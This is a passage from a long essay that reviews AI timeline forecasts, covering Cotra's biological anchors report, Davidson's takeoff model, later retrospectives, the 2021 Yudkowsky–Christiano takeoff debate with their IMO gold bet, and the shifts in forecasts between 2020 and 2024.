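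Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made, and that her method was the most important reason for his timelines apart from trust in other people's judgement. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses critics had raised but argued that the method could still set bounds. The evolution anchor is sensible when used this way. If a search as large as evolution's would surely be enough to produce AGI, then AGI should arrive by the time somebody can afford such a search, even if nobody would ever build AI that way. But this latest date is no reason to expect AGI anywhere near it, and most readers took "about 2050" as an estimate.

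The blogger nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, there will eventually be enough of it for any anchor, however absurd. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander answers that this is one background assumption among many, and that the model adds something substantial by turning it into a date.

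The medium-horizon calculation shows that each has a point. Up to 2045, cheaper hardware closes about 3 of the 11.5 orders of magnitude, rising spending about 5.4, and better algorithms 3, so Moore's law accounts for only about a quarter of the progress towards that anchor. But once spending reaches its limit of 1% of output and algorithms reach their ceilings, nearly all further progress towards the long-horizon and evolution anchors has to come from cheaper hardware. Nostalgebraist was right about this late part of the forecast. He also correctly noted, almost in passing, that the estimate for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

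Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the report's framework but not its numbers. He called it "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines" and compared it to a climate model rather than a line extended through past temperatures. He said people should put their own assumptions into it, including any belief that data was the bottleneck, instead of averaging its answer with those of cruder methods. He disagreed mainly with the computing requirement, which he thought was far too high and might fall faster than Cotra expected. As he remembers it, he went through her spreadsheet, changed each input to what he believed, and got a median of about 2030.

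Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view. If the same framework could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, he asked, why not admit that "the intuition comes first and then you hunt around for parameters"? Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, though he agreed that intuition was still central. They had this exchange years after the event, so both accounts are hard to check. But the 20-year difference came from identifiable inputs that other people could try to measure.

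### Davidson adds AI that speeds up research

Cotra's model leaves out AI's contribution to AI research, so algorithms and chips improve at the same pace whether the best available system is GPT-3 or something close to human level. Tom Davidson added that contribution in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, which speeds up work on algorithms and chips. This increases effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), and the next systems can then automate more tasks.

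The feedback brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander. The change is fairly modest because the feedback is weak until AI can already do a good share of research, so it mostly shortens the last part of the wait. It has a larger effect on takeoff. In Alexander's summary of the model, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in the model is continuous throughout, but he compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous too but dangerously steep.

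Davidson considered it a significant weakness that he had not modelled companies' incentives to invest in AI research. He had also left out the time it takes people to move to new work after AI takes over their old tasks. He expected this delay to slow the wider economy more than it slowed AI research, where he doubted that AI would replace entire jobs one by one.

### Checking the inputs against five years of data

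In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer evidence, using Epoch AI's data on trends in AI development along with estimates of how much research current systems could already automate. *Takeoff speeds update* reports that the predicted date for full economic automation moved from around 2040 to 2030. In February 2026, Alexander used Crox's comparison of growth rates to assess Cotra's report. He thinks she was broadly right about spending and hardware prices and badly wrong about algorithms.

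Some of the annual growth factors appear in Alexander's text, and the rest follows from them by division.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the largest training run | 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The right-hand column is consistent, since 3.6 times 3.0 is 10.8 and rounding accounts for the difference. The left-hand column is more doubtful, because Alexander's account gives the figure of 3.6 twice with different meanings, as Epoch AI's growth in physical computation and as the older forecasters' growth in effective compute. One of them could be a copying error. But 3.6 looks plausible for Cotra, because her central assumptions for the medium-horizon anchor average about 3.6 a year between 2020 and 2035. They are higher before 2025 and between 2 and 3 afterwards.

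Because the growth compounds, the difference between the two columns changes the date a lot. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year (12 divided by the logarithm of 3.6) and about 12 years at 10.7 times. Starting from 2020, the gap would close in 2042 or 2032. Even the later date is earlier than Cotra's median because her growth rates fall over time and some of her anchors imply a gap much larger than twelve orders of magnitude.

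Correcting only the growth in physical computation shortens the 22 years to about 18, while correcting only algorithms shortens them to about 13. On these figures, Alexander is right that algorithms were the main error, accounting for about three quarters of the shortfall in growth.

Cotra had pointed to the weak spot herself, writing that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model and expected many readers to change her assumptions. Her main source was a 2020 study of ImageNet, a photograph-labelling test. In it, Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 researchers could match the 2012 performance of the network AlexNet with about 44 times less computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown by about 68% a year. Cotra reduced this rate to about 30% because researchers had been able to work directly on a narrow, well-defined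 test, while nobody yet had a transformative model to improve.

If she had used the study's figure unchanged, the 22 years would have been about 18. The rest of the error came from the study, or from applying it to something it had not measured. Alexander argues that algorithms improve fastest on tasks with a lot of room left for improvement. By 2019, AlexNet's performance was easy to match, and researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match it with less compute. Building each year's most advanced models is a harder problem, and algorithms for it have improved several times faster. Cotra had expected the opposite, that progress on a narrow benchmark would be faster than progress towards a transformative model.

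Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress also matter, though they get less attention than her growth rate. She allowed the medium-horizon requirement to fall 1,000-fold over the rest of the century. Algorithms improving threefold a year would reach that limit in a little over six years, by 2026. Physical computation would then have to close the remaining 8.5 orders of magnitude alone, which would take until about 2035 at Epoch AI's rate. Without the ceiling, the date would be about 2031. Correcting Cotra's growth rate in 2020 but keeping her ceilings would still have given a date several years later than those Alexander now considers reasonable.

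The threefold-a-year figure is also unsettled. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* combines several estimates into about fourfold, and suggests about sixfold when counting improvements that help more at larger scales. These estimates would make Cotra's error worse, but the spread between them is wide enough to move a forecast spanning twelve orders of magnitude by a couple of years.

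Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress fits the usual picture of her as too cautious, but her forecast of spending looked bold at the time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared her inputs with predictions from superforecasters at a 2022 tournament and found substantial differences on hardware costs, spending and algorithms. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, whereas Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025.

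Alexander's retrospective is less convincing on the anchors. He argues that the anchor based on seconds is "ruled out" because AI systems can now do many tasks that take people hours. But he relies on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks, whereas Cotra's horizon measures how much experience it takes to learn anything from one training example. A model could train on one-second predictions and then work for a day, and Cotra listed this as one way the short-horizon anchor might turn out to be correct. METR's results therefore don't rule out that anchor, and they even favour it if the systems got most of their ability from short-horizon training.

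Crox's date of 2030 depends on both the corrected growth rates and new estimates of what AI can already automate. Alexander notes that the date matches what people currently expect. That is a reason to find the revised model reasonable, but it doesn't test the model, because 2030 hasn't arrived yet.

### Was it one bad number or a bad method?

Alexander concludes that Cotra did nearly everything right, but that one wrong number made her forecast wrong. A reply on LessWrong argues that the method was unsound from the start and that Yudkowsky's criticism of it was still valid.

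The reply's main argument is that rough estimates work only when people know roughly what determines the answer. For example, one can estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying guesses about how often people buy cars, how long a sale takes, and so on. If five such guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the answer will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. This works because people know roughly how cars are sold. If nobody knows what determines the computation that AGI needs, one of the guesses could be wrong by any amount, and estimating the others carefully won't help.

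The reply argues that averaging across six anchors doesn't solve this. It compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts ordinary growth, but with a 10% chance that the return of Christ ends all economic activity and a 10% chance that visiting aliens multiply it. The two extremes cancel out, so the central forecast looks sensible, but a prime minister who saw the working would lose confidence in the economist. The writer admits that the comparison is ridiculous. It is also unfair to the evolution anchor, which Cotra used to estimate the computation needed for a brute-force search and gave a weight of only 10%. But it does answer Alexander's defence that the extreme anchors make little difference because they cancel out. They cancel because the weights Cotra chose by judgement happen to put 35% on each side of the middle.

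David Roodman, an internal reviewer, raised a related concern in April 2020, before the draft came out. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he mainly criticized the "ecumenical" way the draft combined different approaches.

The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has arrived. Since 2024, companies have improved their systems by letting them compute for longer while answering a question, as well as by training them for longer. Alexander accepts that this changed the trend in time horizons but doesn't think it is the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky meant. The LessWrong reply says it is exactly what Yudkowsky meant, because it changed how ability grows with computation. Another reader objected that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so the gain is small compared with the gains from training. Yudkowsky did not say in advance how large a change would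 count, so the disagreement can't be settled now. However, effective compute has remained a useful measure, more so than his criticism suggested.

Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and he has done better on the date so far, since both the measured growth rates and most informed opinion have moved in his direction. But he expected it sooner partly because he thought people would find something better than deep learning, whereas deep learning itself improved faster than Cotra had assumed. His argument allowed for either, so he deserves credit for the direction. However, the argument is hard to prove wrong because it gave no date of its own and predicted only that AGI would come earlier than Cotra estimated.

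A commenter on Alexander's post suggested instead that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer beforehand. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the result looked respectable again. Alexander replied that she had little choice about that rate because hardly any other studies existed. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020 she had other ways to reach an earlier date. That doesn't show that pressure stopped her from using them, and her aggressive version did give transformative AI a 45% chance by 2036.

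Crox and Alexander have shown that effective compute grew about three times as fast each year as the older forecasts assumed, and that this alone moves the date by about a decade. They haven't shown that the brain was a good guide to how much compute is needed, and Yudkowsky's main complaint was that it wasn't. Faster growth makes errors in that estimate matter less, because an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by three years at 10.7 times a year, compared with more than five at 3.6 times. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are still thirteen orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly thirteen years of growth even at the faster rate.

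Only a transformative model could test the anchors directly. If a company trained one in 2030 with 10²⁸ FLOP, and algorithms had improved threefold every year since 2020, training it with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 6 × 10³² FLOP. That lies between the short-horizon and genome anchors, and is about a fiftieth of the middle value of Cotra's distribution. Kokotajlo would then have been right that her requirement was too high, but she would have been off by less than two orders of magnitude, with a distribution that spanned more than fifteen.

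## What did Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about in 2021?

Cotra's forecast assumed fairly steady progress. Shortly before he criticized her report in print, Yudkowsky debated this kind of assumption in a chat channel with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. The debate began on September 14, 2021, according to MIRI's index of the conversations, and Cotra joined a week later.

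The argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson expected smooth progress from many specialized advances.

### The four-year doubling

Christiano had set out his position in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. He called this a slow takeoff, but Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts quotes next to Christiano's test, reserve "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

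Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very valuable, so companies would use it widely and invest heavily in improving it. By the time an AI could take over the world, it would be competing with an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research. AI would also speed up AI research while people were still doing much of the work. In one simple version, AI's output doubles every year until AI contributes more to its own progress than people do, after which the next doublings take six months and then three.

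Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might not have even 10% of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that people have, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if each produces 1.001.

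Yudkowsky also thought that laws and bureaucracy would keep the intermediate systems from affecting the economy much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approving it takes months. AI might therefore become far more capable without any sign of it in economic growth figures.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful. He therefore expected AI's usefulness to rise gradually. He also thought housing and medicine would matter little at first, and that rapid growth would begin with chips, data centres and factories, where regulation is less of an obstacle.

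Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on how quickly AI would go from subhuman to superhuman than their arguments suggest. In *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, the transcript of the later sessions, Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky thought this could take anywhere from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out two hours but found two years plausible. They disagreed more about how much weaker systems would change the world before then.

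### AlphaGo and the chess engines

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and asked him what a graph of chess-engine strength over time would look like. Yudkowsky guessed it would rise a little faster around Deep Blue, level off, and jump again with DeepMind's programs, though he had no strong opinion. Christiano posted a list of computer chess ratings by year. He believed its last entry reflected only an early use of neural networks, so he didn't know how much difference the networks had made either.

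Christiano measured the progress of Go programs in "stones", each equal to 230 points on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, was close to that trend. It was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. The best human players were only one or two stones stronger than that version.

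AlphaGo Zero, the later version that learned without human games, was much further above the trend. (Christiano called it AlphaZero, but cited the AlphaGo Zero paper.) It was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano reduced that lead somewhat to account for better hardware and a rating method that exaggerates differences at the top. He had started the day by estimating a lead of about five years, and ended up at about ten.

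Christiano attributed the jump in computer Go to how little anyone had previously invested in it. DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had been working on, so it made many years' progress at once. He expected fewer jumps like this in important technologies, because more people work on them and soon find the easy gains.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the unit because they made the past look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. Yudkowsky also objected that he couldn't remember anyone in the field announcing a year in advance that programs were about to beat professionals. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed. Christiano said that an earlier research paper had made AlphaGo easy to predict. When Yudkowsky asked whether he had said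 so at the time, Christiano went to look through his old comments but didn't report finding a prediction.

By Christiano's own figures, a program got about ten years ahead of a decades-long trend. His explanation is plausible, but he gave it afterwards. It does suggest a way to tell the two views apart, because it implies that jumps should become rarer as more money and people go into AI. Yudkowsky expected them to continue, including in the most advanced systems.

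### What this means for dates

If Christiano is right, forecasters can measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate to the level they care about. He thought extrapolating trends had worked extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting. His view is also somewhat reassuring while growth is normal, since a four-year doubling has to come before the most extreme changes. Yudkowsky asked what Christiano would conclude if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025. Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if this meant engineering on the scale of the solar system, but not if it only meant that things felt crazy.

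If Yudkowsky is right, every trend could continue as expected until the end, and nobody could use those trends to predict when it will come. A graph of computing power doesn't show how much is enough for AGI, or when somebody will find the right algorithm. Ordinary economic growth wouldn't show that the end is far off either. He also warned that "trend lines permit anything", meaning that people can always find a line that fits once they know what happened.

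They tested this on the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast, which used the trend in computing prices to estimate when computers would have the power he thought a humanlike machine would need. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to have it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Yudkowsky read the forecast as a failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had meant the personal computer, and Christiano pointed out that 2030 was a reasonable date by Yudkowsky's own standards. Moravec predicted the trend in computing well, but the trend still gives dates 20 years apart, depending on which price the reader thinks matters.

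A sudden takeoff is compatible with any date, since someone could find the missing piece in 2025 or in 2055. But Yudkowsky also expected AGI soon. Cotra argued that Yudkowsky's predictions for the years before 2030 should therefore differ somewhere from those of people who extrapolate trends.

### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky kept telling Christiano that events would surprise people who thought as Christiano did. Christiano wanted him to back this up with predictions, and offered to bet on almost anything, including test scores, wages, the price of computing and the economic value of language models.

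Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which, just as he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015. For any particular trend over the next few years, he would probably give the same answer as a superforecaster. He would have preferred to bet on a whole collection of trends, but he and Christiano never settled on one.

Christiano (2022) later offered a bet on growth in the LessWrong copy of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave more than a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that the bet was unsatisfying because it would be hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

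In November 2021, they found a question that would be settled sooner: whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high school students, by 2025. Christiano first thought this was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, because four correct answers out of six are sometimes enough for gold and some problems suit machines. He settled on 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. They staked no money, and Christiano later recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16%.

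They didn't agree on exactly the same terms. Christiano was predicting that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would win gold at it. Yudkowsky had written that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. On the page for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, Christiano later explained how he would judge the result:

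- The developer had to have the system ready before July 15, 2025, and couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems.
- The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- Only fully correct answers counted, with no partial credit.
- The developer couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.
- Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

No AI had reached a gold-level score when the 2025 contest began, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). OpenAI announced one right after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed on the Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), its experimental model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access,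 and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming the result. The July date met both men's deadlines despite their different wording.

### How much the medal shows

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%. Someone who had considered them equally reliable should therefore now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67% to 33%. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's approach only a 10% chance of being better should raise that to about 18%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, which would hardly have changed anyone's mind.

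Even a factor of two is probably too large an update on whether takeoff will be gradual. The calculation is only valid if the two percentages followed from the two theories, and they didn't. Christiano raised his own figure within a week without learning anything new about AI. He wrote in advance that the bet would provide little evidence about how well extending trends works, because this area had almost no trend to extend, or about progress in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. One reader thought a win should increase the weight given to Yudkowsky's view by only about 5%, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

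Christiano said that an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. At 30%, he did not consider a hard takeoff very unlikely even before such a result.

The case for earlier dates looks stronger to me than the case for a harder takeoff, but that judgement has to be based on how the gold medal was won, not only on the fact that it was won.

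Christiano had thought the most likely winner was a fairly traditional theorem prover in a year with convenient problems. OpenAI instead credited general methods. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei denying that the approach was narrow or specific to the task. A general language model that improves with more computation fits a gradual picture at least as well as a sudden one. Yudkowsky hadn't expected the result either, since he had given it a 16% chance.

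### What has happened since

Progress in AI itself has mostly looked the way Christiano described. In 2021, he predicted that coding assistants would start out bad, improve gradually, and eventually make programming much faster. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Coding systems have since improved through many releases, and Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Effective compute has also grown steadily, though much faster than Cotra assumed.

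They also disagreed about how to fix GPT-3's apparent lack of understanding. Christiano thought that larger models, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough. Yudkowsky expected a major change in architecture to come first. Later models overcame much of the problem while keeping the same basic design, the transformer, which favours Christiano's view. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two couldn't agree on what counted as a major change. When Christiano listed some possible innovations and Yudkowsky classified them, Christiano concluded that large changes were already happening more than once a year.

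Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that $10 trillion would be much stronger. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. The money is spread over many projects, but this is closer to the huge industry Christiano expected than to a small team surprising everyone.

Yudkowsky's best evidence is that world output is still growing at an ordinary rate, even though AI can now do mathematics that Christiano had thought was probably out of reach. Christiano had said that a big gap between what AI seemed able to do and what it did would count in Yudkowsky's favour, as would slow growth of the AI industry. The gap exists, but the industry has grown very quickly.

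Normal growth so far doesn't refute Christiano, who expected the acceleration to come later. But his prediction is hard to reconcile with the early AGI dates that many people now give. If world output first doubles within a single year in 2031, a four-year doubling has to begin by the start of 2027 for his prediction to hold. A later AGI date would leave more time for that slower doubling.

AI could also improve smoothly and still fail the test. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple case where AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. By then the economy has roughly doubled over the previous four years, so Christiano's prediction just holds. If AI's output instead grows fivefold every year, the one-year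 doubling begins when AI produces only a third as much as people. The economy has then grown by only about 50% in four years, including 3% annual growth in human output. An economist would see the sudden jump that Yudkowsky predicted, even though AI had improved at a constant rate.

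## Why did forecasts move so much closer between 2020 and 2024?

While Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how AI progress would unfold, many people around them changed their forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Eli Lifland left the best records of when and why they did so. They saw the same new systems but changed their forecasts at different times, and some of their reasons had little to do with recent advances in AI.

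### Kokotajlo moves first

The AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's past statements and turned them into medians.

| When | Median | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
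| August 2021 | 2029 | A median of about 2029, as he later recalled |
| Late 2022 to the end of 2024 | 2027 | A median for AGI and, in November 2023, for automating 99% of remote jobs |

Kokotajlo had given only a probability for 2040, so the AI Futures Project reconstructed the first two medians by guessing the rest of the curve. The 2030 figure is his own, but it is for the point after which it would be too late to change the outcome, and that point could come before AGI. Some of the 20-year drop in 2020 may therefore reflect the change of milestone.

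The AI Futures Project gives no reason for that drop. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Cotra posted her draft report that September. The timing fits Kokotajlo's later account that he put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got about 2030.

In the four years after November 2020, his median moved by only three years. It stayed at 2027 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. He wrote that he already had a median of 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and that things had since gone mostly as he expected. Because he already expected fast progress, he had little reason to change his forecast when it happened.

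### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 affected forecasts partly because it fitted a pattern researchers had already described. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers increase its computation, data and parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its error was close to what these laws predicted.

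Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), turned this into an argument about AGI. Gwern, an independent writer, had been sceptical of such ideas since 2004. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and thought that returns might already be diminishing. He used this formula for the error:

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

GPT-3's training used 3,640 units of computation, each about 10²⁰ FLOP, which gives a predicted error of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would give 1.24. The error falls predictably, but each tenfold increase in computation reduces it by only about 10%.

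Gwern was most surprised that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. It could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. He concluded that a simple network, if made large enough, could develop abilities that researchers had expected to require special designs.

His explanation starts with what a model has to learn in order to predict text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to correct its guess for each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

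Further gains in prediction are tiny on average but require more understanding. For example, learning to write "she" rather than "he" for a woman named Janelle lowers a model's prediction error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People's error is about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern thought that closing the last few tenths of a bit between models and people would require a model to reason about causes, keep track of who is alive, and follow what characters in a story want.

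The strong scaling hypothesis is that simple networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour as they are made larger and trained on enough varied data. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of a mind before scaling it up. He guessed that this would take DeepMind another decade or two. If the strong version is right, the date of AGI depends mostly on when somebody pays for enough computation, which Cotra was trying to estimate.

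Gwern himself wrote that the argument had always felt like a magic trick, since the last few tenths of a bit might require more text than exists, or a model might go on memorizing facts without learning to reason. He knew of nobody who could say what a model with 30% less error than GPT-3 could do. The formula predicts error, so using it to forecast anything about jobs or research, let alone the year AGI will arrive, requires a further assumption.

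He also mixed up units when he thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, which are about 1.44 times as large. In the same unit, the error fell by only about a quarter. Correcting this helps his case, because it means another thousandfold increase in computation would reduce the error by slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

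The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but argued that the models wouldn't be smart in any way GPT-3 wasn't and predicted that they would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning. Language models' gold-medal results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad are hard to reconcile with that prediction. But by then companies were also training models by trial and error and letting them compute for longer before answering, so the results don't show that training models to predict more text would have been enough.

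Gwern's argument won people over gradually. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that the GPT-3 paper met "much scoffing" when it came out, and in 2020 he doubted that it would start an arms race. As late as March 2022, one LessWrong user wrote that someone had spent many hours explaining the scaling hypothesis to them, and that they could now see a path to AGI by 2040.

### Metaculus moves away and back

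Metaculus forecasts from the same years don't show a steady move towards earlier dates. Its best-known question opened on January 18, 2020. The original title was Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* The criteria stayed the same under the later title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020). A single system has to do four things:

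- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for programs that imitate people in conversation.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Yudkowsky had asked about in 2017.
- Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
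- Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be integrated enough to do things like explain its reasoning on an exam question. A typical college graduate could easily do all of this, but a machine that did it might still be unable to do most jobs.

The estimate for this question changed as follows:

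| Date | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 |
| April 20, 2022 | 2032 |
| March 24, 2023 | About mid-2025 |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander linked the April drop to three releases: DALL-E 2, which made pictures from descriptions; PaLM, a large new language model from Google; and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how to train a better model with the same computation. The drop puzzled him because none of the three seemed a bigger advance than GPT-3. Forecasters had halved their estimate of the time left until AGI in response to the kind of news that he thought had come four or five times in the past decade.

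Alexander also worried that an information cascade, in which people copy one another's beliefs without adding evidence, might have contributed to the shift. Many AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. His post contained little new about dates, but it frightened people.

New forecasters may also have moved the median. Readers of *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noticed that many people had just joined the question. By one count, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers gave earlier dates than everyone else, the median would move to what had been about the 38th percentile. That could make it several years earlier even if none of the original forecasters changed their minds.

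One participant moved his estimate from 2034 to 2026 for a reason that applied mainly to this question. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system that could handle both language and video games, but DeepMind did so in May 2022 with Gato.

Metaculus had a second, harder question about "general AI". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies its criteria, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send images and audio. *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (Gaensbauer, 2022) records that the median for this question was still 2045 on April 20, 2022, 13 years later than the median for the easier question. Someone quoting "Metaculus on AGI" that day could have meant either date.

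ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong (2023) wondered in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* whether this was the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. The commenter titotal replied that there would be no AGI within ten years and that a bubble was coming. The two-year forecast for weak AGI has already proved too early, and the page for that question, which was Anthony's, later showed an estimate of October 2027. The delay may be partly because few developers care about *Montezuma's Revenge*.

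### Cotra's ten years

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance, and the first three came mostly from thinking harder about the question.

She had previously pictured a transformative model as one that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems doing AI research could make the field ten times faster, building one would take about one year.

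This also changed what the model would have to learn. Cotra had seen little evidence since 2020 that models could be trained with less compute to pick up unfamiliar skills as well as humans do. But she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need that ability, because they could learn from the huge amount of code programmers have written, which shows much of their reasoning.

Third, she gave more weight to the possibility that a brain-sized language model would be enough. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds of experience per data point, while a language model needs about one second.

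The remaining four reasons were:

- Profitable AI would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and AI could do some of the research itself.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale. Cotra had already given this an 80% chance of working, so two more years of success made only a modest difference.
- Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

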